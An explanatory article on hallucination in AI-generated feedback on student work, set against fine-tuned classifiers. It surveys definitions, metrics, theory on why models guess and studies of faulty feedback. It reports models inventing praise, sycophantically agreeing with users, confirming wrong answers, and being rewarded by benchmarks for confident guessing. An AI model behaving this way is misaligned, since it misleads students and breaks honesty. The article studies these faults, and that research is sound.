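# Hallucination and unreliability in AI-generated educational feedback, compared with fine-tuned classifiers

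## What are the two ways of automating feedback?

Automated feedback is commentary on a student's work written by software, either in place of a teacher or alongside one. The work may be an essay, a computer program or a two-line answer to a science question, and the commentary usually tells the student how good the work is and what to do next. Schools want such software mainly because individual comments take so long to write. Linn and Gerard report in *Assessing and Guiding Student Science Learning with Pedagogically Informed Natural Language Processing* that middle-school science teachers said they spent up to ten minutes per student writing comments during an online unit, or about five hours for a class.

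Two kinds of system now automate feedback. A fine-tuned classifier chooses a label from a fixed list, and the software displays a message that a person wrote in advance for that label. A generative model, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT, writes the message itself, one word or part of a word at a time. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes how, before large language models, some developers trained classifiers on past student answers to select predefined messages, but those systems could not comment in open-ended text. Generative models can, but they also hallucinate, meaning that they produce fluent statements that are false or that the available material does not support.

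### Judging the work and wording the message

To give any feedback, a person or program must first judge the work and then write a message about it. In a 2008 review summarised by Chen and colleagues, the education researcher Shute makes a similar division, in which feedback should verify whether the answer is correct and elaborate on the correct answer or on what went wrong.

Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *The Correct Answer Trap*, show how much depends on the judgement. In their example, a student works out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign because the question contains negatives. The answer, −3, is correct, but the same rule would also give −3 for (−5) − (−8), which equals 3. A program that checks only the answer will confirm the faulty rule, however kindly the feedback is worded. Imran and Bulathwela conclude that if the diagnosis is wrong, the quality of the feedback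 is irrelevant. That is a little too strong, as their own proposed design suggests. When the system flags a possible misconception, it can ask the student to explain the method, which does no harm if the student's reasoning was sound.

Some generative systems keep the two steps separate. *Exploring LLM-Generated Feedback for Economics Essays* (2025) describes one that uses a rubric, the written criteria for an assignment. For each criterion, the model finds the relevant sentences in the essay, decides whether the essay satisfies the criterion, and only then writes a message that guides the student without giving away the answer. A plain request to "give feedback on this answer" combines the steps, leaving no separate judgement for a teacher to inspect.

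### One answer, two systems

Suppose a science teacher asks why a metal spoon feels cold, and a student writes, "the spoon feels cold because cold flows into my hand." Heat actually flows from the warm hand into the cooler spoon, and the metal conducts it away quickly, so the skin cools. The student has the direction of flow backwards and treats cold as a substance.

The answer is invented, but the idea behind it is common. *Heat, Energy and Temperature Concepts of Adolescents, Adults and Experts* (Lewis and Linn, 1994) recorded the belief that metals attract, hold or absorb cold. *Problematizing “cold” with K12 science teachers* (Alvarado, Wittmann and colleagues, 2016) reported on 447 middle-school students who answered two multiple-choice questions about objects in contact with ice or icy water. Even after instruction, 60% chose an answer involving the transfer of coldness on one question,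 but fewer than 30% did on the other. A student can evidently hold this idea alongside a conflicting one and use whichever the question brings to mind, which makes the judging step harder than it looks.

A classifier built for this question might have six or seven labels, among them "treats cold as a substance". It assigns that label to the student's sentence, and the software looks up the matching message: "Which is warmer, your hand or the spoon? Which way does heat travel between them? Look again at the animation of the metal and wooden bars, then rewrite your explanation." Every student with that label gets the same message. If a student adds that metal lets the cold through faster than wood does, the message doesn't address it, even though it is a sound observation within a mistaken theory.

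Classrooms have used a very similar system. *Designing Automated Guidance to Promote Productive Revision of Science Explanations* (Tansomboon, Gerard and colleagues, 2017) describes one used with a question called Spoons, in which students explain whether a metal, wooden or plastic spoon will feel hottest after 15 minutes in hot water. A program called c-raterML scored each explanation from 1 to 5 according to how well it linked scientific ideas, and the score determined the guidance. Students with low-scoring answers were told to redo the explanation with evidence from the unit, while those at level 4, whose answers already had one complete link, were prompted to compare the actual temperatures of the three spoons. The scorer was an older statistical model rather than a fine-tuned one of the current type, but here too software scored the answers and people wrote the guidance in advance.

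A generative model receives the question, the student's sentence and some instructions, and writes new feedback. It might write: "Nice work bringing in conduction! You're right to think about what moves between the spoon and your hand. Which of them is warmer at the start, and what does that tell you about the direction?" The closing question is good, arguably better than the stock message, because it builds on the student's own idea that something moves. But the opening praise is false, because the student never mentioned conduction and may now believe that "cold flows into my hand" is what it means.

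Classifiers can mislead students too. If a classifier gives the label "treats cold as a substance" to an answer that correctly describes heat leaving the hand, the student is corrected for a mistake they didn't make. But the set of possible messages is finite, so a teacher can read them all before the lesson, which is impossible with everything a generative model might write.

### How developers make the models

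Both kinds of system usually begin with pretraining. Developers run a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, over a huge collection of text and gradually change the numbers so that it gets better at predicting missing or upcoming words. For generative models, the collection includes textbooks, essays, online forums and academic websites, as Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025) explain in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, and the task is to predict the most probable next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. To write a reply, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. The result reads like expert prose on almost any subject, but no separate step checks each sentence against the student's work.

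Prompting means steering the finished model with instructions alone, without changing its adjustable numbers. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, and a few-shot prompt contains a handful. In the 2024 paper *On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments*, Jia, Cui and colleagues used a few-shot prompt with OpenAI's GPT-4. They told the model that it was an instructor responsible for feedback on project reports and gave it five reports with a real instructor's comments.

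Fine-tuning, by contrast, continues the model's training and changes its numbers. It needs labelled data, meaning student answers paired with expert judgements. Linn and Gerard describe how their project collects such data for c-raterML, which also learns from human scores. The researchers gather more than 1,000 answers to one question from schools similar to those that will use the system. Two people practise with the rubric until their scores agree reliably, then score at least 1,000 answers. This takes a lot of work and helps only with that question. Linn and Gerard add that new students must resemble those whose answers were used in training.

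The model that developers fine-tune for classification is often an encoder, which turns text into numbers and does not write. The best known is BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers). Given the spoon sentence, BERT produces a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects how the words relate to one another. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, so the vector for "cold flows into my hand" should be closer to the one for "the spoon gives off coldness" than to the one for "my hand loses heat". A small final layer converts the vector into a score for each label, and the model picks the label with the highest score. Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder and the final layer together so that this label matches the experts' label as often as possible. PyrEval, which Sheikhi and colleagues tried out on middle-school essays about roller-coaster physics, also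 uses vectors, but to detect which main ideas a passage expresses.

Fine-tuning does not by itself prevent hallucination. A closed list of messages controls the wording, whichever model chooses from it. Alongside the prompted GPT-4, Jia and colleagues tested BART, a model they had fine-tuned on 434 project reports and the instructor's comments on them. BART wrote free text, and it hallucinated too. A prompted generative model can also return only a label and leave the wording to a person. Imran and Bulathwela used Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 26B this way when they compared them with a fine-tuned BERT on the same student answers.

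### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) includes an audit of recent papers on the subject and finds that only 35% of them define it as a confident incorrect response, the definition it recommends. Under that definition, a model that answers "I don't know" has not hallucinated. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) recommend that every evaluation state the reference "world" against which it checks a model's output. Evaluations of feedback should do this because a comment can be wrong about the student's answer or about physics, and these errors require different checks.

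The most widely used division is between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input, which for feedback means the student's work and anything else the model received. Jia and colleagues give the example of a comment that a report lacks a test plan when the student has provided one. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the input can neither support nor contradict. For example, the comment "you clearly enjoyed the experiment with the metal bars" is extrinsic because the spoon sentence doesn't show whether the student who wrote it enjoyed the experiment.

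The invented praise for mentioning conduction could be classed as intrinsic or extrinsic, depending on the definition. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a benchmark for hallucination, count content that the input does not support as intrinsic, which would include the praise. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used "intrinsic" only for output that misrepresents information in the source, and called added information extrinsic. Jia and colleagues seem closer to this second definition, since their example of an extrinsic hallucination is a remark about small text in a student's code screenshots when the report had no images. Two studies could therefore agree on which sentences are false but report different proportions of each type, so it is safer to compare their totals.

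An extrinsic statement can be true. Maynez and colleagues, who studied one-sentence summaries of news articles, found that a model had added the correct year of an election when the article didn't give it. They argued that such additions are acceptable when they are factual. Feedback usually needs them. For example, a student may need to hear that metal conducts heat faster than wood, even though this appears nowhere in the student's answer. A test of feedback therefore has to check claims about the student's work against that work, and claims about the subject against the course materials or established knowledge.

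Faults other than false statements should be named separately. "Add more detail" is poor advice for the spoon answer because more detail about flowing cold would not help, but it asserts nothing false. A rubric by Scarlatos and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues review, scores "does not make any incorrect statements" and "provides a good suggestion" as separate items. Feedback may also miss the problem. In *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of university instructors with language models, 15.0% of the instructors' comments flagged a misconception, compared with 4.8% to 7.4% of the models'. Counting hallucinations would not reveal that gap, because a comment can leave out the misconception and contain no false statements.

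Inconsistency is a separate problem. Generative systems commonly select each token with some randomness, so the same answer submitted twice can be marked "partly correct" the first time and "incorrect" the second. At least one verdict must be wrong, even if neither message contains an invented fact. A fine-tuned classifier normally returns the same label for the same text every time, though that label may be wrong.

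### What the scores measure

Studies of these systems report their results in a few standard measures. The simplest is accuracy, the share of answers a system labels correctly, which can be high even for a useless system. For example, if experts judge that 80 of 100 student answers meet a criterion, a system that labels every answer "met" without any analysis has an accuracy of 80%.

Macro-F1 exposes the trick by scoring each label separately. For a given label, precision is the share of the system's uses of the label that were right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it found. F1 combines them:

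F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "met", precision is 0.80 and recall is 1, so F1 is about 0.89. For "not met", the system found none of the 20 cases, so F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.44, so the rare label counts as much as the common one.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, asks how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

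kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. The experts use "met" 80% of the time and the system uses it 100% of the time, so they would agree on "met" by chance in 0.80 × 1 = 80% of cases and on "not met" in 0.20 × 0 = 0%. Observed agreement is also 80%, so kappa is 0.

A second system might catch 10 of the 20 failing answers and wrongly fail 10 of the 80 good ones. Its accuracy is again 80%, but its macro-F1 of 0.69 and kappa of about 0.38 reflect that it has learned something.

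Education data are often far more lopsided than this. In the set that Imran and Bulathwela used, only 1.6% of 20,964 mathematics responses combined a correct answer with a misconception, so a program that never flagged this combination would be right about 98% of the time and would help none of those students. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. *Towards Just-in-Time Adaptive Feedback* (2026) reports a test in which systems had to identify the type of error in students' essays about their strategies. A fine-tuned classifier scored higher than a few-shot prompted model on accuracy (50.0% to 42.4%) but lower on macro-F1 (0.28 to 0.34).

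The same literature also uses two measures related to kappa. Quadratic weighted kappa suits ordered scores because it penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The penalty for confusing level 1 with level 5 is sixteen times the penalty for confusing level 4 with level 5. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters, even when some of them skipped some answers.

All of these compare one label with another, so they test the judging step. Free text has no such answer key, so someone usually has to read it sentence by sentence and decide what is unfounded. When two annotators did this for 1,430 sentences of generated feedback in the study by Jia and colleagues, their kappa was 0.69. Even careful readers who had the student's report disagreed about some sentences, which makes any published hallucination rate uncertain.

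## Why do generative models say things that sound right but are wrong?

In November 2025 researchers asked three chatbots, running GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek, what the letters PGGB stand for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it didn't know. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a paper written largely at OpenAI, gives this example. It argues that pretraining produces some false statements even when the training text contains none, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing.

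### From predicting text to judging it

Pretraining adjusts a model so that the probabilities it gives to texts match how often such texts occur. Kalai and colleagues study the best case, in which the training text contains no errors. They divide all plausible texts into a valid set, V, and an error set, E. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to texts in E, which is how often it generates a falsehood.

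A model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors, and neither would one that repeated training documents word for word. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues noted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, that neither model achieves the goal of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of language.

The central step of the argument links writing to a simpler yes-or-no task, which the paper calls Is-It-Valid. Half the items in this imaginary test are valid statements drawn from real text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, that counts as a verdict of "valid", and anything lower counts as "error". Kalai and colleagues prove that

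error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is how often these verdicts are wrong. The ratio of valid texts to errors, |V|/|E|, is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of real text that falls in that group. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if there were a gap, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

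Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so every date is classified as an error, including the correct one. This misclassifies the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is how often a random guess at a birthday is wrong.

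This is obvious for one birthday without a theorem, but the theorem holds for any language model and any kind of error. If a model's probabilities cannot separate true statements from false ones, the model will generate false ones.

### Facts that appear only once

Pretrained models rarely misspell words or get a country's capital wrong, because spelling follows patterns and capitals appear often in training data. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one that was missing from its training data. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) used a method of Alan Turing's to estimate how many such facts are missing. The method uses the share of observations that have occurred exactly once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new.

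The 2026 paper extends their result to models that answer questions and can decline to answer. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and the singleton rate is the share of them whose question is answered exactly once in the training data. |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The third term shrinks as the data grow, and is about 0.005 with a billion examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

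The errors come from facts the model never saw, not from the singletons, which only indicate how many unseen facts there are. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that an answer missing from the training data cannot influence the model's output, so the correct answer might as well be drawn at random after training has finished. The supplement also describes a learner that memorises every answer it sees and guesses the rest. This learner's error rate comes very close to the lower bound.

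Other hallucinations need a different explanation. Titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, so few should be singletons, yet language models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be a cause, since a network has to store much more than titles. Models can also miscount letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because it processes chunks such as "SEE" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word and reached the right answer, 1. Counting letters is closer to giving feedback than recalling a birthday is, because the model has the relevant text in its prompt.

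### Why tests reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it helpful and truthful. This post-training removes many falsehoods, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it would remove more if the usual tests did not penalise caution. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing could raise a model's score but never lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, points out that even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

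Ranking models by accuracy alone can hide how often they give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined 63.2%. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

The proposed alternative is to choose a confidence threshold t and state it in the question. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer now costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is

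q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when q is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. A guess that is 60% likely to be right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so declining is better. Under ordinary grading the same guess would be worth 0.6. Some school and university entrance exams have long deducted points for wrong answers in this way.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the scheme on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, stating the scoring in each question. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero on average and would have done better by declining every question. The researchers also tested a safeguard: the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy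 would have discarded it. But the safeguard also removed false answers, and with a stated penalty of 1 point it raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

This shows that models are rewarded for guessing, but not how much of their hallucination comes from that incentive and how much from missing knowledge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes without separating them by experiment. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence by changing the reward during training. Giving moderate credit for "I don't know" cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Incentives evidently matter, but the result doesn't show how much hallucination better incentives could prevent.

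### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no training method can eliminate hallucination. Their argument comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. They treat a language model as a program that returns one output for each input, and the truth as a function that gives the one correct output for each input. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong output for at least one input.

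Suppose a table has a row for every model at every stage of training and a column for every possible input. If the correct answer to the first input differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second input differs from the second model's, and so on down the diagonal, then every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to the second input differs from the answers of the first two models, the correct answer to the third differs from those of the first three, and so on, then every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

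Xu and colleagues' proof works, but it treats as truth a function built to contradict the models, with no tie to chemistry or history. Their definition of hallucination is also much stricter than the ones used for feedback, since "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be the one correct output. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers that outputs "I don't know" to everything else. By their definition it never hallucinates, while by Xu and colleagues' definition it would hallucinate on almost every input. OpenAI maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain, and Xu and colleagues maintain that they are inevitable, but much of this disagreement is over what "hallucination" means.

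Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is inevitable, and they give a less artificial example. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A model that must answer yes or no will therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. Students do ask whether a loop will end, but most loops in an introductory course are simple enough for the question to be answered.

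In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but dispute its importance. Even infinitely many inputs can together be very improbable. If someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, infinitely many possible outcomes take more than 20 tosses, but their combined probability is about one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that there is a training method that makes the probability of hallucination as small as anyone likes, whatever the truth is.

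They assume that every answer in the training data is acceptable and that there is enough data, which may mean an enormous amount. Their method memorises questions with their answers and returns an empty text for any question it has not seen. It succeeds because, with enough data, nearly every question that anyone asks has come up before. They use the method only for the proof and do not recommend it for practical use. Feedback could not realistically meet the data requirement, since the training data would have to contain nearly every essay before a student wrote it. The result does rebut the idea that computability theory explains everyday hallucinations, but it gives teachers no reason to expect them to be rare.

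Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, raise a different objection, that incentives are not the root cause. They blame the transformer, the network design behind current language models. They argue that it learns which tokens tend to occur together but has no way to register whether a statement is true, so it continues the pattern even where the training text is sparse. In their earlier experiments, an external program checked each claim against a structured store of facts and blocked those that failed, and no false answers got through. This is good evidence for external checks where such a store exists, but it does not show that changes to training must fail. The rest of their case is conceptual.

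They also contend that a transformer has no means of withholding an answer, though GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of questions. They respond that "I don't know" is just another learned sequence of tokens. Perhaps so, but something in the model distinguishes, imperfectly, between questions it will get right and questions it won't. When the instructions told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, it was right on 22% of the questions it attempted. Without that instruction, it declined most questions and was right on 43% of those it attempted.

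### Training on what people prefer

Post-training also uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) review evidence that raters favour answers that agree with them. They cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues that found sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with the user, in five deployed assistants. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (2026) warns that sycophancy is especially dangerous when researchers ask for feedback on their own interpretation, because agreement reinforces what they already believe.

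A student who submits an explanation is in much the same position. But Kalai and colleagues note that preference training has also reduced some falsehoods, including common misconceptions. For the student who wrote that cold flows into the hand, it could therefore make the model more likely to correct the misconception or more likely to agree with it. The evidence from 2024 doesn't establish how strongly models released since then tend to agree with users.

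### From birthdays to feedback

None of the theoretical work above tests feedback on student writing, so applying it here is an inference. Statements about the subject should be the safer part of the feedback, because facts such as the direction of heat flow appear in many textbooks and so, like the names of capital cities, are repeated far more often than most people's birthdays.

A model can in principle avoid false statements about a student's answer. It cannot have learned about a new answer in training, but the answer is in the prompt, so the theorem about singletons does not apply. Kalai and Vempala write that there is no clear statistical reason why models must hallucinate about a supplied text, since a check against the text could catch the errors.

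These errors probably occur because the prompt is only one influence on the next token. Explanations of why metal feels cold very often mention conduction, and teachers' comments very often begin with praise. "Nice work bringing in conduction!" is therefore a likely opening for feedback on the spoon question, even when the student didn't mention conduction. Generic praise is even harder to catch. "You explain your reasoning clearly" would be plausible after almost any answer, so it won't stand out in the model's probabilities or to a teacher who reads it quickly.

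A model can also give wrong feedback because it does not know what a teacher means by the terms in a rubric. Suppose a teacher gives marks for "evidence" and means measurements from the class's own experiment. If the rubric exists only in that school, it was not in the model's training text. Putting the rubric in the prompt helps, but if the prompt does not define "evidence", the model is likely to use a more common meaning, such as any supporting fact. Kalai and colleagues call this missing information latent context. Their theorems leave it out because nobody could identify the error from the prompt and response alone.

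Long comments also have more chances to go wrong. Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains even one falsehood. As an illustration, if each comment makes ten independent statements, and each statement has a 97% chance of being true, about 26% of the comments will contain at least one falsehood. Measured rates depend on the model and the task.

The incentive to guess may also affect feedback. When a student's sentence is ambiguous, the best response may be to ask what the student meant, but a model whose training rewarded definite answers is more likely to judge the sentence without asking.

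### Why a classifier errs differently

Kalai and colleagues base their argument on errors in classification, and a fine-tuned classifier makes mistakes for many of the same reasons. It can lack the capacity to represent a distinction, or be given answers unlike those in its training data. Kalai and colleagues also prove a bound for multiple-choice questions, where the model picks from a fixed list. Their example is an old kind of language model that uses only the previous two words. It must finish both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Since the last two words are the same in both, it will be wrong at least half the time on average.

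A classifier that counted words and ignored their order would have a similar problem. "Heat flows from my hand to the spoon" and "heat flows from the spoon to my hand" contain exactly the same words, so it would have to give both the same label. BERT takes word order into account and can learn to tell them apart, but only if the difference affects the labels in its training examples.

A classifier has to pick a label, so it guesses even more than a generative model does. Unless the developers add a "none of these" label or a minimum score, a student who writes about football instead of spoons still gets one of the seven science labels. The resulting message may be completely wrong for that student, but it can only include praise for mentioning conduction if that praise is already on the list.

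## How often is generated feedback wrong or inconsistent?

In a 2024 study, Jia and colleagues compared feedback from two systems on the same 50 project reports from a graduate software course. Two annotators read the feedback sentence by sentence and marked anything that the student's report contradicted or could not confirm. They marked 23.5% of the sentences from GPT-4, which had five examples in its prompt, and 27.1% of those from BART, which the researchers had fine-tuned on the instructor's earlier comments.

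Intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the report, made up 16.0% of BART's sentences and 9.8% of GPT-4's. For example, GPT-4 recommended a table of contents to students who had already included one. Extrinsic hallucinations, which the report cannot confirm, made up 11.1% of BART's sentences and 13.7% of GPT-4's. Jia and colleagues suspected that BART had learned misleading patterns from its training data, and that GPT-4 lacked information about the course and so gave irrelevant advice, but they did not test either explanation.

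These percentages only roughly measure the rate of false statements. One generated comment asked for code in a larger font. The font was small, but the annotators counted the sentence as a hallucination because the input contained no information about font size. They also counted a suggestion to add mock-ups because it was irrelevant. GPT-4 often began by summarising the report, and these accurate but unhelpful sentences lowered its percentage. Both models are long out of date, and the study is mostly of historical interest, but later audits have had the same difficulty deciding what to count.

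### A statistics exam with the answers supplied

GPT-4 had no model answer in that study. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined how often feedback is wrong when the model is given one. In January 2024, 70 students at LMU Munich took a mock exam in introductory statistics on a platform called StudyLabs. The platform sent each answer to GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version, with the question, the correct answer and the scoring guidelines. GPT-4 wrote 2,389 pieces of feedback on 38 exercises.

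The author who grades the real exam read all the generated feedback messages and flagged anything that might mislead or confuse a first-semester student, from a single wrong word to a wrong explanation. A second author checked the flagged messages. They concluded that 167 messages (6.99%) contained at least one error.

Of the 167 faulty messages, 137 were about wrong answers, where students most needed help. About 11% of the feedback on wrong answers was faulty, compared with less than 3% of the feedback on right ones. The average student received 34 messages in this one exam, and between two and three of them were faulty.

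The errors were also concentrated in a few exercises. Thirteen exercises produced none, while two produced at least 30 each. In one of those two, the exam introduced a new table partway through a set of questions, but the model kept using the old one and gave almost half of the students the wrong quartiles. In the other, the model treated a variable that recorded whether a household had any children (1 for yes, 0 for no) as the number of children. Ten more messages told students that 0.3021 euros was incorrect and that the answer was 30 cents, very likely because the sample solution was in cents. Another 14 showed one formula for chi-squared, a measure of association between two variables, while explaining a different way to calculate it.

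Fewer than five messages contained what Herklotz and colleagues call hallucinations, such as mentions of birds and fish in feedback on a question about people who own cats or dogs. The larger groups of errors came from misreading the exercise or its sample solution. A teacher who anticipated these errors could have prevented some by repeating the new table or stating the unit.

Herklotz and colleagues divide the errors by how easily a student could notice them. A rejected answer of 0.30 euros or an English word in German feedback is irritating, but most students will see what has happened. A beginner is much less likely to catch a fluent explanation that confuses ordinal variables, whose values have an order, with nominal ones, whose values don't, because they are reading it to learn the difference. The researchers don't count the messages in each group, so the 6.99% doesn't show how many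 errors were of the more harmful kind. They also class mistakes like the wrong table as easy to notice, which seems optimistic, since a student who was unsure about quartiles might well believe the feedback.

A message can also be free of errors but teach very little. The researchers coded 276 messages about four of the exercises by the kinds of help they contained, using an extended version of a scheme by the education researchers Hattie and Timperley. Nearly all of the messages (97%) explained why the answer was right or wrong, and 68% contained praise or another personal remark. Only 44% explained the underlying concept, and 21% suggested how students could monitor their own learning, which took up only 4% of the text.

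### Conversations about criminal law

The same version of GPT-4 appeared to do much worse in a law course. In *GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All*, Alimardani and Jane (2025) describe SmartTest, a chatbot they built for criminal law tutorials at the University of Wollongong in 2023. Its hidden prompt contained the questions, an answer guide and instructions to offer hints instead of answers. Students used it for up to ten minutes in each of five rounds, and the researchers reviewed 178 conversations.

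A chatbot response counted as an error if it gave incorrect information, failed to correct a wrong or partial answer, or was confusing. Errors included replying "That's correct!" to a wrong answer and only then stating the right one. Giving part of the answer away did not count as an error, although it was one of the chatbot's main problems.

In the first three rounds, students worked through hypothetical criminal cases, and between 39.5% and 53.5% of the conversations contained at least one error. The last two rounds used short-answer questions, and the share fell to 26.9% and then 6.3%. Alimardani and Jane attribute the drop partly to the simpler questions and partly to the new format, in which the chatbot asked a fixed series of questions instead of following the student's lead. They also improved the prompt between rounds, so the effect of each change can't be separated from the others.

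Some of the errors are hard to explain. When the chatbot asked about the sentence reduction for an early guilty plea, one student typed "yay", apparently in reply to earlier praise, and the chatbot responded that this was absolutely correct. Other errors take legal knowledge to notice. One student applied the rules of extended joint criminal enterprise to a case that called for those of ordinary joint criminal enterprise, and the chatbot did not correct the mistake.

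Both errors in the final round involved the same question, whose answer was two aims of sentencing, rehabilitation and specific deterrence. Two students answered "rehabilitation", and the chatbot encouraged them to find the other aim. They then answered "deterrence", which it accepted as "specific deterrence". When other students began with "deterrence", the chatbot corrected them or asked them to try again. Alimardani and Jane had tested many possible answers before the class, but not "rehabilitation" followed by "deterrence". The round had only 32 conversations, so each further student who answered in that order would have raised the error rate by about three percentage points.

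### Mathematics and programming

Feedback in mathematics has to address the student's method as well as the result. For *MathEDU*, Hsu, Tang and Yen (2025) collected 4,048 written solutions from six university students, and three experts in mathematics education marked the mistakes and commented on them. In one problem, two trains of equal length travel in the same direction at 46 and 36 km/h, and the faster takes 144 seconds to pass the slower. A student correctly calculated that the faster train gains 400 metres in that time, but gave 400 metres as the length of each train. The teacher explained that the faster train has to cover the combined length of both trains, so the result must be divided by 2.

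A generated comment on this solution could go wrong in many ways. It could accept 400 metres as correct, or blame the conversion from kilometres per hour, which was fine. Hsu and colleagues distinguish seven types of fault:

- misjudging the final answer
- pointing to the wrong step
- misunderstanding the student's approach
- miscalculating
- leaving out an essential step
- using imprecise terms, such as "area" for "volume"
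- adding so much detail that the main point gets lost

The researchers had GPT-4o sort the comments into these types five times each, then reviewed the results by hand. The comments came from Meta's Llama 3, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o1-mini, and a small version of Llama 3 they had fine-tuned to write feedback. Few comments from any of the models closely matched the teachers'. GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama 3 often skipped steps or miscalculated. The fine-tuned model was concise but tended to misjudge answers and use imprecise wording. o1-mini made fewer errors but wrote far too much. In a separate test of locating mistakes, it also reported some that did not exist, marking formulas as wrong when a student had left a correct solution unfinished.

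In early tests on programming exercises, language models often found real errors but also made false claims. Chen and colleagues review two of these tests. In a 2023 study, Balse and colleagues had GPT-3.5 explain the logical errors in 30 student programs. It identified at least one real error in 28 of the programs, but 15 of the 30 explanations contained an incorrect statement, and only 10 were fully correct and complete. Estévez-Ayres and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on 52 programs that run several tasks at once. The models caught most of the real synchronisation errors, but at best 44% of the errors they reported were real.

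*Beyond Score Accuracy* examines feedback from three 2025 models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 3,041 answers to computer science questions. The prompt included the instructor's ideal answer. The study recorded what kinds of remarks the feedback contained but did not check whether they were true. On the weakest answers, graded 0 to 2 out of 10, instructors pointed out a misconception in 31.5% of their comments, compared with 5% to 7% for the models. The models included praise in 47% to 57% of their comments on these answers, compared with 22.6% for the instructors.

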